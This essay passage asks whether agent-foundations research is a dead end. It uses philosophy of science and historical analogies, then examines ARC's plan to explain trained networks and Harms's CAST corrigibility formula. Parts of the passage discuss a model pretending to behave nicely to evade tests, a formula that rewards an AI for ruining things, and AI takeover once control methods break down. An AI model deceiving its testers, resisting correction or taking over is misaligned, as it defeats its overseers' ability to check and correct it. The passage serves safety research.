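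Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this standard lets people carry on with anything. A funder can't use it to decide when to stop supporting a programme.

The work of the philosopher of science Larry Laudan is more useful here because it separates the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. Suppose an old research tradition has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves five more each year. A scientist could reasonably rely on the old tradition's theories and still spend her career on the new one.

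Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than all its rivals, according to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990). She criticises this rule, with particular attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Even if Laudan was right, his rule doesn't show that nobody should pursue a slower tradition. A field that put everyone on its fastest tradition would have nobody working on an alternative if that tradition stalled.

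A fall in agent foundations' share of research is mainly evidence about whether researchers think it is worth pursuing, since they can leave the field without doubting any of its theorems. A dead end isn't worth pursuing for its stated aim, but a line of research can also stop being worth pursuing for other reasons.

### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence would bear more directly on whether ample resources would help:

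1. Someone proves that the aim is impossible.
2. The programme repeatedly misses milestones that its researchers set in advance.
3. Its central idealisation turns out not to fit the systems it is supposed to describe.
4. A rival approach solves the same problems.
5. Effort becomes plentiful and the results still don't come.

A proof that a theoretical programme's goals are impossible would show it to be a dead end. A large amount of work without results would be almost as conclusive, because the programme would then have been tried with the resources it had lacked.

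Missed milestones are weaker evidence because researchers in sound programmes are often too optimistic. If sound programmes miss half their milestones and dead ends miss 95 per cent, a single miss is weak evidence of a dead end, but four independent misses in a row are about 13 times as likely in a dead-end programme as in a sound one. Each milestone needs a date and a clear test of whether anyone has reached it.

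Every theory idealises, so a poor fit with real systems matters only if nobody can correct for it. Physicists start with a frictionless pendulum, then add friction to improve their predictions. A theory of ideal agents would be in trouble if adding the limits of real systems, such as preferences that vary with context, invalidated its theorems and left nothing useful in their place.

A rival's success shows that a programme is unnecessary, which is a good reason to stop it, but doesn't show that it could never have worked.

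Experimenters can often run such tests quickly. Arb Research lists a 2025 report by a Google DeepMind team on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a network. The team got negative results when it tried the tool on practical tasks, and lowered the priority of this research. Anyone who disagrees with that decision can examine the results, whereas MIRI's decision to part with its theorists came with no comparable results.

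### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to put mathematics on a secure footing. Mathematicians would write it down as a formal system, with fixed axioms and rules, and then prove that the system could never produce a contradiction, using only methods too elementary to reasonably doubt.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about consistent formal systems that have a mechanical list of axioms and include basic arithmetic. Each such system leaves some statements about numbers undecided, and none can prove its own consistency. The elementary methods Hilbert had in mind seem to be available inside these systems, so those methods can't prove the systems consistent either. Most logicians concluded that nobody could achieve Hilbert's original aim, however many mathematicians worked on it.

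Much of Hilbert's programme survived, though. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by adding one principle that went beyond Hilbert's elementary methods. Logicians later showed that those methods can justify a substantial part of ordinary mathematics, though not all of it. Hilbert had also asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any statement follows from a set of axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, and Turing's proof helped found the theory of computation, which is Altair's model for agent foundations.

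A programme can be a dead end for its stated aim and still produce some of the most useful mathematics of its century, so anyone calling it a dead end should specify which aim has failed. That mathematics is little comfort to people who needed the original aim achieved, such as those relying on agent foundations to make AI safe.

Gödel could refute Hilbert's aim because Hilbert had made it precise. The general aim of agent foundations is too vague for anyone to prove it impossible. Theorists have proved narrower goals impossible, such as full trust between an agent that acts on proofs and a successor that uses the same proof system. They then changed the agent and continued, much as Gentzen changed the permitted methods. This is legitimate as long as the new agent is still the kind they wanted to understand.

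### Hand-built expert systems

Expert systems show what happens when a rival approach wins. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred hand-written rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's own physicians. Soon afterwards, the Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to check and complete customers' computer orders.

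The main weakness of expert systems was that they relied on handwritten rules. Developers had to get these rules from experts, who often couldn't say how they made their decisions, and then rewrite them whenever the facts changed. XCON eventually had thousands of rules. Programs that learned from examples avoided most of this work, and they took over tasks such as recognising speech and translating text, which researchers had found very hard to reduce to rules.

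The rival approach made it unnecessary for most purposes to try to write enough rules by hand, but nobody proved that people couldn't. Companies still use hand-written rules for jobs such as calculating tax, where the rules already exist and the program must follow them exactly.

Christiano's estimate in *Returning to ARC* bears on whether empirical alignment has done the same to agent foundations. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. By "break down" he means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. On his estimate, existing methods could probably be enough in principle, although he thinks developers might still use them too carelessly to prevent a takeover.

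A commenter questioned whether these methods had ever worked, pointing out that current models do not reliably do what people intend and that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards. Nobody can settle this yet, because the hardest alignment problem concerns systems that nobody has built. Expert systems, by contrast, lost to programs that people could compare with them on the same tasks.

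### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are the best-known counterexample to the argument from decline. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to classify patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such networks cannot do.

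The standard small example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and fires if the total is more than a threshold t. To fire for either input alone, it needs a > t and b > t. To stay silent when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so a unit that gets those three cases right will wrongly fire when both inputs are on, however it is trained.

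A second layer of units solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third fires only when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers had no good general way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert guessed that studying layered networks would be "sterile", and for years relatively few people worked on them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains layered networks by working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Interest rose, then fell again until a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

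In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed the popular story that *Perceptrons* ended neural-network research. He argued that Minsky and Papert's results left room for interpretation, and that people came to read them as a verdict on all neural networks because the rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, was establishing itself and controlled much of the money and authority. Some groups had already moved to other work in the 1960s, when they couldn't find a way to train networks with several layers. The lull therefore had a technical cause as well as a social one. The theorems were correct, but people applied them to networks they didn't cover.

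Anyone who concluded in 1975 that neural networks were a dead end because fewer researchers were working on them would have been wrong. Neural networks also passed the test of whether a programme progresses when it gets plentiful effort, since they improved greatly once researchers had far more data and computing power.

But people remember this case because the field recovered. Plenty of research programmes shrank and never did, and nobody has a list of them from which to work out how often a shrinking programme was sound. Even in the lean years, neural-network researchers could also train a small network and see whether it worked, an advantage that agent-foundations researchers lack.

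### The facts ARC could not explain

The argument from decline isn't about any particular definition or theorem. Two critiques from 2025, both by people who had done the research, are examples of more direct evidence. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and set out his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. ARC recommended his posts to its readers.

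ARC hopes to find mathematical explanations of trained networks. A computer would build them while the network trained, then use them, without people reading them, to estimate risks that testing can't reveal. For example, a company that runs only 10,000 tests and sees no catastrophe can't tell whether the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. The plan relies on a conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than a statement of the fact. Matolcsi finds this dubious. The Hadamard conjecture is a hard case, because most mathematicians believe it although ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it.

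Matolcsi's biggest worry, however, was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves American history, which no analysis of the network could recover, so ARC would have to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But it can't accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, because a model that was only pretending would fit that description too. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts ARC could accept without explanation from those it couldn't.

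ARC's answer at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what mattered. Matolcsi thought this led to another problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that is planning to deceive people. He knew of no way to direct the search to the right questions.

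He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, though he thought people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He admitted that he had never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of the plan. He also said the stakes were so high that he would have felt obliged to work there if his estimate had been any higher. His estimate was therefore partly a decision about his career, and the specific obstacles are better evidence than the number.

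In the comments, someone at ARC suggested that a more modest goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, might avoid the problem of brute facts. After more thought and discussion, they conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

In 2026 ARC gave a bolder reply. It now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern where the data come from. For instance, someone should be able to work out from a chess program's internals how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of roughly the same size, meant to help with any typical question about it, so ARC no longer plans to choose which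 questions deserve an explanation. It would still have to select facts about the data, and proposes to prefer simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" over claims such as "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

The reply concedes that these changes make the plan look a lot more ambitious. By Lakatos's standard, that counts in the plan's favour, because the revised version includes more claims about what researchers should be able to do and is easier to refute. In a degenerating programme, researchers would have widened the category of brute facts until it covered every failure. But the reply doesn't show that the plan works, and Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the research to discuss it.

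### How the ARC plan could fail

ARC has since published an account by one of its researchers that makes the plan easier to judge. Its main principle is that, for any type of network, some method should use the network's internals to predict its average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is a demanding standard for accuracy, but it takes a lot of computing, since cutting the typical error to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many samples.

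The researcher gives an example from number theory. Score each whole number up to about a billion as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and 520 of them score +1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. ARC's kind of method starts from an argument that the scores should balance out, and corrects only for the numbers checked. Their scores add up to 40, so its estimate is 40 divided by about a billion, or 0.00000004. The approach is attractive for safety because it doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and a deceptive model might behave well in every test.

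ARC has an algorithm that tracks statistics of the signals from layer to layer, and it beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. But trained networks are not random, and their structure makes them both capable and possibly dangerous. The researcher reports that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

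ARC's programme also faces something close to an impossibility result. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training could hide a model's workings that well, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this by watching the network throughout training, starting before anything is hidden. Matolcsi pointed out that this could fail in practice, because a company might refuse to train a new model from scratch and keep adjusting an old one whose early training ARC had missed.

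In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC's plan about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers obsolete. He thinks all computational phenomena very probably have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. If the plan fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

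That milestone has a date. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, so outsiders can measure some of its progress. If a year passes without one well-understood example from a trained network, that will be much better evidence about ARC's approach than the number of people working on it. It would be only slight evidence about agent foundations, which uses different mathematics.

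### A formula that rewarded ruin

The other critique is closer to MIRI's founding agenda because it concerns corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes designing AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, developed this proposal, known as CAST, in 2024. He would remove all other goals because any of them would give an AI a reason to resist correction.

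Harms also tried to define this kind of empowerment mathematically. In a simplified form, the AI maximises the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

Here v and v′ are two randomly drawn sets of values that a person might have, and f(v′, v) is what the AI brings about when the person's real values are v′ but their behaviour expresses v. The formula compares how well things go, judged by v, when the person acts on v and when they act on v′. The difference is supposed to measure how much the person's choices matter.

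In 2025 Harms reported that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the universe. An invented example shows why. A person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Getting the preferred drink is worth 1 to them, getting the other is worth 0, and a wrecked kitchen is worth −10 whichever drink they prefer. An obedient AI always serves the drink the person acts as if they prefer. A destructive AI also serves that drink if the person's behaviour doesn't match their real preference, but wrecks the kitchen if it does.

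| | Obedient AI | Destructive AI |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same (half the time) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ (half the time) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI scores eleven times as much. When the two sets of values are the same, the wrecked kitchen affects both terms equally and cancels out. When they differ, wrecking the kitchen lowers the subtracted term and so raises the score. People's behaviour usually matches their tastes, so this AI would nearly always wreck the kitchen.

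Dropping the subtracted term fixes the example, since the obedient AI then averages 1 and the destructive one −4.5. But Harms worries that without that term, an AI that was unsure what someone wanted might accumulate power, because power is useful for most things people could want. He recommends abandoning the formula except as a cautionary tale.

He also found two flaws in his case for CAST that don't depend on the formula. He had hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining faults, so that developers could approach the goal in small steps. The researcher Jeremy Gillen convinced him that this was too optimistic, because an AI whose behaviour is nearly right might need an entirely different design to become fully right, and a change that large could make things worse.

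The remaining flaw is that developers can't safely run a very powerful AI to find out whether they have fixed a fault. A mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise can drive the car to check. Without a theory of which signs to look for, developers may only train away the symptoms they can see.

Harms still thinks that CAST is the best available target. Gillen disagrees and, according to *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that attempting it would make an early superintelligence behave any better. Empirical work on CAST could help settle this, but there was essentially none when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025. Harms wanted collaborators to start some.

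This critique refutes the formula completely but the broader proposal only in part. It also strengthens the case for theory, since Harms concludes that developers have very little hope of reaching corrigibility by trial and error without a much better understanding of minds. It is worrying, though, that none of the researchers who read the formula seem to have noticed the problem, even though Harms had published it with a warning not to trust it. He found the mistake himself while working on a toy problem at someone else's request. Agent foundations has so few people that a serious error in a central definition can go unnoticed for a year.

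### Agent foundations against the tests

| Test | Agent foundations so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the aim is impossible | Proofs rule out particular methods and kinds of agent, not the general aim | Not met |
| Repeated failure at milestones set in advance | Researchers have set very few milestones with dates | Never tried |
| Idealisation does not fit the systems of interest | Evidence from language models is mixed, and some results don't assume ideal agents | Not met |
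| A rival solves the same problems | Experiments improve current models, but nobody has shown that they will work on AI too advanced to check | Not met |
| No return from plentiful effort | At most about 18 people worked on it at once, on McAleese's figures | Never tried |

The table marks three tests as "Not met", but for some of them this is only a weak defence of the programme. The programme comes closest to meeting the test about idealisation. The lack of an impossibility proof is partly because theorists have stated their aim so vaguely.

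Agent-foundations researchers are partly responsible for the lack of milestones. MIRI's founding agenda listed problems but set no timetable. The closest a current researcher has come to setting a deadline is Altair's guess that he may need a few more years to reach a testable theory. If researchers never say when a programme should have succeeded, it can't fail by missing milestones, and that shouldn't count in its favour.

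These tests are probably too hard to meet, and most dead ends probably fade away without a proof or a decisive trial. A funder doesn't need to show that a programme is a dead end before she stops paying for it, because she can reasonably decide that other research is a better use of the money. But she shouldn't describe that decision as a discovery about the mathematics.

### Could AI supply the effort?

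Until recently, testing what agent foundations could achieve with plentiful effort would have meant hiring hundreds of mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Arb Research found ten outputs in agent foundations for the year to November 2025, and at that rate the field would need about 72 years to produce 722. No independent party has verified the collection, and OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Even if a large fraction of the manuscripts are wrong or trivial, mathematical labour is becoming much cheaper.

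Some theorists are already trying to use language models in their research. Christiano writes that these models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort. Much of the work suits them because ARC wants estimation methods for many types of network, and each is a separate problem with a clear measure of success.

The main objection is that theorists lack the right definitions, and more proofs won't supply them. For example, ARC hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, such as by tampering with a camera instead of protecting a diamond. ARC's researcher reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture. Without one, even a system that could prove any theorem would have nothing to prove. Christiano also fears that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term,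 so that human judgement would still limit progress.

Even if an AI had written a correct Lean proof that some agent maximises Harms's formula for corrigibility, the agent would still have been a disaster. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but it can't check in the same way that the definition captures what people mean by corrigibility.

Yet the formula also shows how mathematics could help if it took much less time and effort. Refuting the formula took one example of a harmful AI with a high score, and searching for such examples is much closer to ordinary problem-solving than inventing a definition. If theorists could submit a proposed definition and get back its worst consequences the next day, they could discard bad ones far faster. They might still not find a good one, but they would have something like the quick feedback that neural network researchers had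 in their lean years.

A fair trial would have to test work on precisely stated open problems separately from work on ideas that still need definitions. Theorists could publish a list of each, with the first including problems such as finding the best possible regret bounds for Appel and Kosoy's learners. For comparison, they could add problems of similar difficulty from another branch of mathematics. AI systems would get the same large budget for each list, and judges with no stake in the programme would assess the results after a fixed period, say two years. Engineers would then try the best results on trained models, against simpler methods such as a clearer prompt.

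If AI systems solved most of the precise problems and engineers could do nothing with the solutions, a shortage of proofs would no longer explain the lack of applications. The remaining defence would be that the definitions were wrong, and the systems' attempts to find better ones would test it. If they were making conceptual progress in other fields but still found no definition of corrigibility or agency that survived a determined search for counterexamples, the case for calling agent foundations a dead end would be strong, because the field would have received much of the effort that people never gave it. If the systems were poor at forming concepts in every field, their failure here would reflect their own limits and would not show that agent foundations was a dead end.
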